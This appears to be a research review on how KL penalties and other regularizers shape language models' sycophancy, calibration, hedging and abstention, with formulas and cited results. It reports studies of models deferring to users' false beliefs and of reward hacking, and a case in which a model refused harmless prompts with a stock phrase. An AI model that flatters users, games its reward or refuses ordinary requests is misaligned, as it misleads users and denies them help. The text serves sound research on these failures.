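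The paper's own method uses the reference model to filter responses. It ignores correct responses to which the reference model assigns very low probability, which may be lucky guesses, and wrong responses to which it assigns very high probability, which may contain mostly sound reasoning. The method also gives more weight to pairs that the model being trained ranks wrongly. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it improved discrimination by up to 15%, with accuracy comparable to GRPO's or better. The reference model's probabilities can therefore be useful in training without a penalty that pulls the model towards them, although the improvement reflects the combined effect of the filtering and the weighting.

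Two other sweeps show how β affects reward, but not how confident the models became. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tested whether a stronger KL penalty could stop a model from writing worse responses to satisfy constraints that a program can check. At similar response quality, tuning β alone preserved smaller gains than the paper's own method. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) trained 18 models with each of two KL estimators, varying β from 0.01 to 0.1, and found that the less noisy estimator achieved a better trade-off between reward and divergence.

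*SuperHF* (2023) reports RLHF runs in which the average reward was −2.86 with no KL penalty, peaked at −1.85 at β = 0.2, and fell to −2.13 at β = 0.4. The paper attributes the poor results at low β to unstable training. It also offers rare evidence about refusals, from a model trained with its own supervised method and no KL penalty. Asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, the model replied that the conversation violated community standards. It gave this reply or a close variant to nearly every hostile prompt and to some harmless ones. Its refusal rate alone would make the model seem cautious, but its refusals had nothing to do with doubt, because it had learned a phrase that the reward model scored highly.

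## Does a KL penalty limit a model's deference to users?

A model defers to a user when it changes its answer, or how sure it sounds, because of what the user said. A KL penalty keeps a model close to its reference model, so it limits how far training can change this tendency. The reward mainly determines whether the model becomes more or less deferential.

### When giving way is warranted

Deferring to a user is sometimes correct, because an objection can be evidence that the model's answer is wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and users object three times as often to wrong answers as to right ones. By Bayes' rule, an objection cuts the odds that the model's answer is right to a third of what they were. A model that was 90% sure should drop to 75% and keep its answer, while one that was 60% sure should drop to 33% and switch.

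Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, use two requirements to separate warranted updating from sycophancy. A model's response should change when the evidence in the prompt changes, and it should stay the same when the user adds only social pressure. In their example, a user who explains how the body processes a drug supplies evidence, while a user who says the model should agree because they are a doctor applies pressure. The boundary is less sharp than this example suggests, because a doctor's opinion about a drug is also some evidence, and a model that ignored it completely would be too stubborn.

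Experimenters avoid most of this difficulty by using questions with known answers and counting only changes from right to wrong. But the model's input doesn't identify the objection as part of a test, so some of those changes may reflect reasonable trust in users.

### How the reward and the penalty combine

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Let $A$ be 1 if a response endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. Starting from the optimum for a reward with a KL penalty, they prove that training changes the rate of agreement by

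$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\left(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

where $r$ is the reward and both the covariance and the average are over the reference model's responses. Their paper writes $e^{\beta r}$, because their β is the inverse of the one used here. A larger β in their paper means a weaker penalty.

The denominator is always positive, so the change has the same sign as the covariance. Agreement rises if agreeing responses have a higher average $e^{r/\beta}$ than corrections, and falls if their average is lower.

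Suppose agreeing always earns 1 more than correcting, and the reference model agrees 30% of the time. At β = 1 the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (e − 1), or 0.361, and the denominator is 1.515. Agreement therefore rises by 0.24, from 0.30 to 0.54. Other cases work out as follows:

| Agreement before training | Reward for agreeing minus reward for correcting | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
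| 0.30 | +1 | 0.54 | 0.76 | over 0.999 |
| 0.01 | +1 | 0.027 | 0.07 | 0.996 |
| 0.30 | −1 | 0.14 | 0.05 | under 0.001 |

Weakening the KL penalty makes the model more sycophantic when the reward favours agreement and less sycophantic when the reward favours correction. In the second case, a strong penalty preserves sycophancy that training would otherwise have removed.

Reward models usually treat the difference between two rewards as the log-odds that annotators prefer one response to the other, so a difference of 1 in favour of the agreeing response means that they prefer it 73% of the time. A much smaller bias can still matter when β is low. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons and found that matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred, although no single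 feature shifted the probability by more than about six points. A shift from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward difference of 0.24. In the example, this difference raises agreement from 0.30 to 0.35 at β = 1, and to 0.83 at β = 0.1.

### How far a confident model resists

A model that already rarely agrees changes much less under a strong penalty. Shapira and colleagues explain this with the factor $p(1-p)$ in the covariance, where $p$ is the rate of agreement before training. The factor is 0.21 when $p$ is 0.30 and 0.0099 when $p$ is 0.01. They conclude that the amplification effectively disappears when the reference model is confident in its own knowledge.

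This is only true if the penalty is strong relative to the reward difference. At β = 0.1, even a model that started at 1% ends up agreeing almost every time. In practice, a low starting rate may protect a model for longer than the optimum implies, because small groups of samples would rarely contain an agreeing response to reinforce.

The starting rate also has to be low after the user has stated the false belief, because a model can know the answer and still readily defer to the user. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested the SFT version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 1,000 questions that it had answered correctly. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time when the user objected without suggesting an alternative, and 97.5% when the user named a wrong option.

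### Why a weaker penalty can reverse the effect

The table assigns one reward to all agreeing responses and one to all corrections. When rewards vary within each group, sycophancy need not rise or fall steadily as β changes, because it depends on each group's average reward when the penalty is strong and on the few responses with the highest rewards when the penalty is weak.

Shapira and colleagues give an example in which agreeing always earns 1, while a correction usually earns 0 but occasionally earns much more. Suppose one correction in ten earns 2, perhaps because it explains the user's error unusually well. Corrections then earn 0.2 on average, well below the reward for agreeing. If the reference model agrees 30% of the time, the optimal rates are:

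| β | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 32% | 38% | 42% | 33% | 7% |

If agreeing with the user earns more reward on average but a few excellent corrections earn the most, agreement rises at first as the KL penalty is weakened, then falls as the model concentrates on those corrections. The opposite pattern is more worrying. If corrections earn more on average but a rare kind of flattering response earns the most, training under a strong penalty reduces sycophancy, and a developer who then weakens the penalty could increase it.

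Such averages can also mislead in the preference data. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10%, which are absurd, win only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds of winning are −0.09, so a reward model that fits the data perfectly gives them a lower average reward than corrections.

### A penalty on agreement

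A developer who wants to stop sycophancy from growing could strengthen the KL penalty, but that would also limit everything else the model might learn from the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting an amount λ from the reward whenever the model endorses a false belief. They look for the model closest to the ordinary optimum, measured by KL divergence, among those that agree no more often than the reference model. In this report's notation, the required penalty is

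$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where $m_1$ is the reference model's average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing responses and $m_0$ is its average over corrections.

When agreeing always earns 1 more reward than disagreeing, the agreement penalty λ is 1 at every KL coefficient β, which cancels the advantage. In the example with rare excellent corrections, λ is 0.51 at β = 1, 0.07 at β = 0.5 and zero at β = 0.25, so a developer who changed β would have to recalculate λ.

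The correction returns agreement to its starting rate, 30% in these examples, rather than to zero. It also requires a detector that recognises when the user is wrong and when the response endorses the error, even implicitly. Training could then exploit the detector's mistakes. Because a separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, Shapira and colleagues also derive a single value that holds sycophancy constant on average.

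Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction, but an earlier method works in a similar way. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) trains a probe on a reward model to recognise sycophantic answers, then combines the probe's score with the reward. According to Shapira and colleagues, this reduced sycophancy when the modified reward was used to select the best of several responses.

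### Which way do real rewards point?

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement by taking factual questions and adding a user's wrong suggestion or an objection to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them using public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

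They then tested whether this difference predicted behaviour, using *best-of-N* sampling, in which a model writes N responses and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Raising N is broadly like weakening the KL penalty, because it selects more strongly for reward. Sycophancy rose with N on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

This supports the claim that the reward sets the direction, but the test was not very demanding because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the responses. The 30–40% figure is also uncertain because the agreeing and correcting responses came from different instructions, so the reward models' scores may partly reflect tone. An encouraging style could score well whether or not the content is true.

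Shapira and colleagues also compared a public SFT model with a version further trained by reinforcement learning, and found the further-trained version more sycophantic overall. This can happen even if the reward favours correction on most prompts, because the size of the reward differences matters as well as their direction. The released model may also have learned from a different reward.

### What happened while Claude 2 was trained

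In an early study, Sharma and colleagues showed that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta deferred to users in several ways. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when challenged, and Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. The assistants sometimes abandoned correct answers even after stating high confidence in them.

Two kinds of sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2. The model gave more favourable feedback on work that the user liked, and it más often repeated a user's misattribution of a poem. But sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or SFT had probably contributed to it. A KL penalty that held the model at its starting point would have preserved the sycophancy that was already there.

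The same reward model had a different effect in best-of-N sampling from a version of Claude 1.3. As N rose to 32, the selected responses less often repeated misattributions or changed answers to match the user's beliefs. This fits the covariance result, in which the direction of the effect depends on both the reward and the responses the starting model tends to produce. The two experiments also used different optimization methods and prompts, so the starting model may not fully explain the difference.

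When users stated common misconceptions, the reward model scored a persuasive sycophantic response above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response scored higher 45% of the time. Training could therefore push a model towards or away from agreement, depending on whether the model can already explain why the user is wrong.

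### Rewarding agreement on purpose

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether rewarding sycophancy also damages calibration. The experiment used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on questions with planted wrong answers. The model received +1 for agreeing with the planted answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, so a vague response received a higher reward than a correct one. Confident wording could add up to 0.5. The KL coefficient was 0.1 throughout.

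Sahoo then measured calibration on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, using the probabilities of the four answer letters:

| | Accuracy | ECE | 95% interval for ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 |
| Neutral SFT on correct answers | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 |
| Sycophantic GRPO | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 |

The sycophantic model had the highest calibration error, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.38 against the original model and 0.41 against neutral SFT). Despite the paper's title, the experiment did not find a collapse in calibration. Even a clear increase in error would have been hard to attribute to sycophancy, because the reward for confident wording could also have caused it. The test also did not measure how often the model deferred to users.

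Sahoo suggests that the KL penalty may have been too weak to preserve calibration fully. But the experiment kept β fixed at 0.1, so it can't show what the penalty did. The small change could mean that the penalty protected the model, that 750 training steps were too few, or that this model resists such training. Before training, it had corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. The penalty is the less likely explanation because, at the optimum for β = 0.1, a reward difference of 2 multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. A model that reached this optimum would agree almost every time. Measuring the penalty's effect would require several runs that differ only in β, including one with no penalty.

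### Changing the reward

In experiments, changing the reward has large effects on sycophancy. Blank and colleagues studied Olmo 3's DPO stage, where half of the training pairs have a preferred response from Qwen3-32B and a rejected response from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. In their test, the larger Qwen model gave way to an objection 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%. DPO on these pairs raised the Olmo model's rate from 12% to 35%, while DPO with the preferred and rejected responses swapped lowered it to 0.6%. Both runs used the same KL penalty strength (β = 5), so the swapped labels caused the difference.

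With the swapped labels, however, the model still deferred to the user 82% of the time when the user named a particular wrong option. Its accuracy on the full MMLU test was only 39%, compared with 58% under the original labels, partly because many of its replies contained no recognisable answer.

Blank and colleagues also checked whether the training pairs openly rewarded agreement, which is how Shapira and colleagues explain the bias. Another language model judged that 5.9% of the preferred responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones agreed with the user. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the preferred one just 10.6% of the time. The data therefore appeared to discourage sycophancy, yet training on them increased it. This doesn't contradict the covariance formula, which concerns the reward that training optimises. In DPO on these pairs, that reward reflects all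 the differences between the two Qwen models, including how they react to pressure that never appears in the pairs. A developer who counts agreeable responses in the data may therefore be unable to predict whether training will increase or decrease sycophancy.

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) reduced sycophancy with a reward that can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. For each question, the model writes a group of responses, each with an answer and a prediction of how the rest of the group will answer. The reward favours accurate predictions and answers that are more common than predicted. The share of answers that changed under user pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Training without the reward for accurate predictions did not reduce sycophancy, so the improvement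 depended on the design of the reward rather than on further training alone.

### Has anyone varied the penalty?

A limited search found no experiment that trained otherwise identical models with different KL coefficients and reported each model's sycophancy, though several studies come close.

Mohsin and colleagues used GRPO with β = 0.2 to train models to resist pressure while following the evidence. They report that lower values of β made training collapse and severely reduced how much the model's responses changed with the evidence. A stronger penalty may therefore have helped even though the reward already discouraged sycophancy, a possibility the idealised formula misses because it assumes that training succeeds. However, they report no results for the individual values. They also describe a collapse into short, hedging responses, with the same KL divergence of 0.74, but attribute it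 to having no minimum length, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the lower β.

*The Alignment Paradox* varied β in DPO but measured confidence and errors, not deference. Reducing β from 0.20 to 0.05 raised expected calibration error from 0.370 to 0.389 and the number of confident hallucinations from 1,595 to 1,701, over 22,267 questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, varied the KL coefficient and measured human ratings, which were best at around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. If raters like agreement, choosing the coefficient by their ratings could make the model more sycophantic.

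Blank and colleagues also trained some models with a low β and a high learning rate. These became less sycophantic than models trained with Olmo 3's usual settings, the opposite of what the simple example predicts for data that encourage sycophancy. But the researchers also cut the low-β models' training responses to 20 tokens, so the difference can't be attributed to β.

The same researchers trained the Olmo SFT model with two methods that use no reference model, and it gave way 39% of the time with SimPO and 44% with ORPO. With three methods that do use one, the rates were 42% (IPO), 34% (KTO) and 32% (APO-Zero). The methods also differ in their loss functions and some of their settings, so these results can't isolate the effect of the reference model. All five left the model far more sycophantic than before this training, when it gave way 12% of the time.

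## Do changed probabilities change what a model says?

If an experiment finds that a regularizer lowers a model's token confidence, it is tempting to conclude that the model will sound less sure to its users. That conclusion rests on four claims:

1. The regularizer changes token confidence.
2. The change in token confidence changes answer confidence.
3. The model has access to its own uncertainty when it writes.
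4. Its words follow that uncertainty.

There is good evidence that regularizers change token confidence, from both formulas and measurements. Each of the other claims needs evidence of its own.

### A hedge is also a string of tokens

A model learns the phrase "I might be wrong" from data, like any other sequence of tokens, so its use of the phrase need not reflect how much its answers vary. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on responses that all begin with this phrase. When asked for the capital of Australia, the model gives the phrase a probability of 0.99 and then names Canberra in every sample. Suppose a second model, trained with label smoothing on responses that never hedge, answers Canberra 50% of the time, Sydney 30% and Melbourne 20%. It states every answer as fact, although half of them are wrong.

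Flattening a model's probabilities can make it hedge more or less, depending on how often it hedged before. Suppose a model can open with either a hedge or an assertion. Halving its logits replaces the odds between the two openings with their square root. If the model hedged 99% of the time, the odds fall from 99:1 to about 10:1, so it now hedges about 91% of the time, while a model that hedged 1% of the time now hedges about 9% of the time. Both rates move towards 50%, whether or not the model can answer correctly.

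In *greedy decoding*, a model always writes its most probable token. Halving all the logits doesn't change the text, because the tokens keep the same order. So a regularizer that acts only like a change of temperature can't affect greedy text.

### From token confidence to answer confidence

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia begins its reply with "Canberra" 95% of the time and "Sydney" 5% of the time. After a change in training, it begins with "Canberra" 57% of the time, "Sydney" 3% and "The" 40%. Of the replies that begin with "The", 95% go on to name Canberra. Token confidence in "Canberra" has fallen by 38 percentage points, but answer confidence is still 95%.

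A model's probabilities and what it says are much harder to separate in multiple-choice tests, where a single letter is the whole answer. Much of the evidence on label smoothing in language models comes from such tests, so we can learn little from it about longer replies. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) found that the probabilities of the answer letters were the best calibrated of the confidence measures they compared, with an average ECE of 0.11. When they removed the answer options and let a smaller set of models reply freely, the average probability of the answer's tokens had an ECE of 0.537. They attribute this to token probabilities reflecting how fluent the text is more than how likely the answer is to be right.

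### Does a model have access to its own uncertainty?

A model could work out a confidence rating only when a user asks for one, or form one automatically while processing its answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested which happens, mainly on Gemma 3 27B. They showed the model a trivia question and its own short answer, then asked it to choose a confidence class such as "Almost certain".

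In one experiment, researchers transplanted the model's internal values at the line break just after the answer from one question to another. Values from a low-confidence question lowered the model's stated confidence in a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised its stated confidence in a low-confidence answer, although the question and answer receiving the values stayed the same. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had no such effect. The line break comes before the request for a rating, and the model's values there depend only on earlier text, so they must already contain an assessment of the answer.

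That assessment reflects more than token confidence, since the internal values at the line break explained a substantial part of the variation in stated confidence that the answer's token probabilities did not. The researchers also added a "high confidence" or "low confidence" direction to the internal values just before the answer, where the model computes the logits for the answer's first token. This did not change the stated confidence, but the same kind of intervention at the line break did. A regularizer could therefore change the probabilities of an answer's tokens without much effect on the model's later rating of that answer.

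Models also seem to have more information about their own errors than their stated confidence reflects. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes experiments where probes that read a model's internal values had an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance. It also describes Miao and Ungar's finding that a model's internal signals for calibration and for stated confidence point in perpendicular directions. If so, adjusting one need not affect the other.

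### Do hedging words track confidence?

Ji and colleagues found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls how much uncertainty it expresses. They located it by comparing questions the model answered with expressed doubt to questions it answered without. Adding this direction made Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 express more doubt, and subtracting it made them express less. An intervention can therefore change how much a model hedges without giving it new information about the questions.

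The correlation between expressed uncertainty and semantic entropy in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.59, 0.38 and 0.05 on three sets of factual questions. The lowest figure probably understates the link, because the model declined to answer 43% of the questions in that set. When a model writes "I don't know" in every sample, its expressed uncertainty is high, but its semantic entropy is low because the samples all agree.

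*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports that boosting 20 uncertainty features inside Qwen3-4B also changed how certain its responses sounded, though the effect depended on how probable the item was. Stronger boosts produced more doubt about improbable items. On probable items, boosting moved some responses from "somewhat certain" to "somewhat uncertain", but stronger boosts had no further effect.

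A model might still use hedges consistently but in its own way, for example by writing "perhaps" whenever it is 90% confident. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for this kind of consistency in 13 models on 11 datasets. For each hedging expression, they averaged the model's confidence in the sentences that contained it. They measured confidence by how rarely further samples contradicted the sentence.

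The averages for different expressions were close together. Within a dataset, their standard deviation was typically between 8% and 29% of their mean, depending on the model. For example, with a mean of 0.80 and a typical standard deviation of 17% of the mean, most expressions would average between about 0.66 and 0.94.

Most models seemed to rank the expressions in much the same order on every dataset, largely because of the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When unhedged sentences were excluded, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It stayed at about 0.78 for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. For most of the models, then, readers can learn something about confidence from whether a sentence is hedged, but little from which hedge it uses. The prompts told the models to use a hedge when uncertain,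 so these results may not describe how they hedge without that instruction.

Readers also interpret the same hedge differently. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages to interpret hedged answers and found significant differences between languages. Japanese speakers, for instance, read less confidence into the most confident phrases than speakers of the other languages did.

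### Hedging without matching uncertainty

Some hedges seem to be a matter of style. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, compared 75 essays by human experts, 75 by other human writers and 75 by four language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Bakhshi distinguishes wording that limits a claim or ties it to evidence, such as "some studies suggest", from "performed hesitancy", which mentions complexity or uncertainty without saying what is uncertain. Performed hesitancy was about twice as dense in the models' essays as in the human ones.

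This shows a difference in wording, but not that the models were more certain than they sounded, because Bakhshi did not measure their confidence. The prompts also included an instruction to engage honestly with uncertainty, which the writers of the published human essays had not received, so some of the models' extra hesitancy may have come from following it.

Reinforcement learning can change the amount of hedging without rewarding it. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, trained several models to find the best explanation for a set of observations. In the model whose reasoning they analysed, another language model scored the density of hedges and probabilistic language:

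| Training | Hedging score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.87 |
| GRPO, reward for correct answers only | 0.92 |
| GRPO, with added rewards for how the model used the evidence | 1.37 |

The added rewards favoured reasoning that accounted for all the observations and moved from evidence to explanation. A model that considers several explanations will naturally write "could" and "perhaps" more often. The experiment did not measure confidence, so we don't know whether the model also becomes less confident, or hedges more where it is more likely to be wrong. The scores also describe the model's reasoning, which a user may never read.

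### Habits in stated numbers

The percentages models state as their confidence partly reflect a tendency to produce certain numbers, so they can be less precise than they look. In the multilingual experiment, Terranova and colleagues found that stated percentages were the worst calibrated of the measures and that models favoured multiples of five. Models also sometimes stated less than 25% confidence in their choice among four options. This is incoherent if the model chose the option to which it assigned the highest probability, since the highest of four probabilities must be at least 25%.

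In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave versions of Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Olmo 3 a large set of mathematics questions and sampled ten responses to each. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5. Even among the wrong answers, most had a high stated confidence.

This habit makes later training less effective. Suppose a model is right on 30% of some type of question and always states either 90% or 30% confidence. If training penalizes the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, the average penalty is 0.57 for stating 90% and 0.21 for stating 30%, so the model should learn to state 30%. The gradient that raises the logit of 30% is the difference between those penalties, 0.36, times p(1 − p), where p is how often the model already states 30%. The gradient is 0.09 if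 the model states 30% half of the time, but only 0.0036, about 25 times smaller, if it does so 1% of the time.

Wang and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that included such a penalty. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted between a few habitual confidence levels to match its average accuracy, without getting better at telling which of its answers were wrong. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower.

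Regularizers could matter here, although the experiment did not vary them. A KL penalty would pull the model back towards the numbers the reference model usually states. An entropy bonus could keep the model using rarer numbers, and in the experiment the variety of stated numbers did closely follow the entropy of the tokens that expressed them. But a bonus averaged over a long response would hardly affect those few tokens, and it wouldn't favour low numbers on the questions where they were warranted.

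### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The same training can have opposite effects on the calibration of a model's output probabilities and of the confidence it expresses in words. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 base and instruct models from five families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. When confidence was measured by token probabilities or by agreement among ten samples, the instruct models generally had better discrimination but worse calibration than the base models. When it was measured by stated percentages or hedging phrases, the instruct models were better calibrated. The researchers attribute this improvement to the instruct models being better at following instructions and producing the requested format.

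The model's words did not become less reliable along with its token probabilities. Ma and colleagues' GRPO experiment showed a similar split, with overconfidence error rising for token probabilities and falling for stated confidence. Neither result separates the effects of SFT from those of reinforcement learning.

Xie and colleagues separated the effects of the training methods, but they measured the probability of a class label or, for open questions, the probability of "Yes" when they asked the model whether its answer was correct. With greedy decoding, the model would answer "Yes" to that question whether the probability was 51% or 99%. The experiment therefore shows how the training methods affect output probabilities but does not test their effect on hedging. Liu and Cohan also did not test how SFT and RLHF affect the use of hedging words.

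Probabilities can still have practical effects if software uses them directly. Xie and colleagues built a system that looked up documents whenever the model's confidence in its answer was below a threshold. With the original model, nearly all confidence scores were close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%. After SFT, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. This gave the developer much finer control over how often the system searched, even if the model's wording was just as assertive as before.

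### Abstention

Whether a model answers or declines depends on its confidence and on the threshold above which it answers. Two models that are both 70% sure will behave differently if one answers above 60% and the other only above 80%. Training can change either the confidence or the threshold.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models use their confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain. They first gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the models' confidence. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and warned the models that some questions might have no correct answer.

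GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in the first round. In the second, it abstained on 56.6% and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly. Its first-round confidence predicted its abstentions far better than question difficulty did. A 10-point rise in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and the model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 77%.

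The researchers also changed the internal values of Gemma 3 27B. Its abstention rate was 28.2% without intervention, rose to 66.5% when they added a low-confidence direction, and fell to 7.0% when they added a high-confidence direction. They conclude that higher confidence causes the model to abstain less, mainly by moving probability from the "abstain" option to the real answers.

The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. The researchers derived the direction by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining with questions on which that preference was weak. The direction may therefore partly represent an inclination to abstain rather than doubt about the answer. Their measure of shifted confidence also included the probability of the abstention option, which is nearly the same as the outcome, abstention.

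Token confidence alone is an incomplete guide to when a model will abstain. In all four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for token confidence. The two kinds of confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4.

The 12-point figure applies to calibrated probabilities, so it would be a mistake to use it to predict the effect of a regularizer. GPT-4o's raw probabilities were so extreme that the researchers divided its logits by 4.1 to calibrate them. If a regularizer had halved all the logits, they would have divided by 2.05 and obtained the same calibrated values. GPT-4o would also have chosen the same options, because the experiment used greedy decoding. A regularizer would change GPT-4o's abstentions only if it changed whether the option to abstain outranks the best answer.

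The threshold varies widely between models and prompts. The four models' abstention rates ranged from 27% to 82%, and the researchers excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. In a later test, they told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a given level. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma until the required level passed 80%, but a paraphrase of it worked well on Gemma. A model that rarely abstains may therefore be failing to follow the instruction rather than showing confidence.

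Directly changing how much doubt a model expresses can also change how often it declines to answer. Ji and colleagues adjusted the direction that controls expressed uncertainty so that the uncertainty a model expressed matched its semantic entropy. Averaged over three datasets, Llama 3.1 8B's refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9% and its confident wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3%. Correct answers also fell slightly, from 48.5% to 46.4%, so some of the extra caution was misplaced.

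Despite the warning in the prompt, every question in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment had a correct answer, and three of the four models had to reply within three tokens. The results therefore don't show how reasoning models respond to unanswerable questions, on which high answer confidence can be misleading. Suppose a user asks when a train that leaves at nine will have travelled 120 kilometres, but gives no speed. A reasoning model that assumes 60 kilometres an hour in every sample will always answer eleven o'clock, with 100% answer confidence, when it should have pointed out that the speed was missing. Training only on problems with a checkable answer would give it no practice in pointing out missing information. A test of abstention therefore needs answerable questions to detect excessive caution and unanswerable ones to detect invented assumptions.

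### Which measurements are evidence about honesty?

A measurement can test honesty about uncertainty only if it includes both the model's words and its confidence:

| Measurement | What it is evidence about |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities against accuracy | Output probabilities only |
| Answer confidence against accuracy | Calibration of the answers, not what the model tells users about its confidence |
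| Number of hedges or refusals | Style and caution |
| Stated confidence against accuracy | Whether users can rely on the stated number |
| Hedging or stated confidence against answer confidence | Honesty about uncertainty |
| Abstention against confidence measured without an option to abstain | Whether the model declines when it is unsure |

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) scores how closely a model's wording matches its confidence in its answers. A judge rates how decisive each response sounds, from 0 to 1, and the score falls as the gap between decisiveness and confidence grows. The paper averages the scores within groups of similar confidence and then across the groups. Without this grouping, a model that was 90% confident on nearly every question could score about 0.9 by never hedging. With it, a model that always sounds completely decisive,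 and whose confidence in five equal groups is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, gets those same numbers as its group scores. They average 0.5, which is what a model gets when its wording is unrelated to its confidence.

The score depends on how the judge interprets hedges, and answer confidence only estimates what the model's computations support. Even so, the score could test a regularizer's effect much more directly than ECE on answer letters. For example, a developer could fine-tune two copies of a model, differing only in label smoothing, and compare their scores on the same open questions.

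## How much do regularizers matter beside the reward, the data and the update rule?

A model can become overconfident for reasons unrelated to regularizers. The reward may favour guessing or confident wording, the fine-tuning examples may rarely express doubt, and the rule that turns rewards into weight updates may distort an otherwise sound reward. The reported changes in calibration are often larger for these causes than for regularizers, although the numbers are only partly comparable.

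### Dividing by the standard deviation

The simple version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. The standard version also divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which puts all groups on the same scale. If six of eight responses are right, this division changes the score of each right response from +0.25 to +0.58 and the score of each wrong response from −0.75 to −1.73.

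In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested what this division does when a model predicts the chance of an uncertain event. The model states a probability, a single outcome follows, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gave that outcome. This is a proper scoring rule, so stating the true chance gives the highest reward on average.

Their first test used artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own chance of a "yes", and a minimal model that only had to choose a prediction from 1% to 99% for each category. In the second, Qwen3-4B predicted whether using the gene-editing technique CRISPR to reduce one gene's activity would strongly affect a pattern of activity in other genes. The outcomes came from real experiments, and the researchers evaluated the model on genes whose reduction it had not seen in training. They tested GRPO against RLOO,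 which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group, and PPO, which compares it with a second network's prediction.

| | Synthetic: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | CRISPR: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
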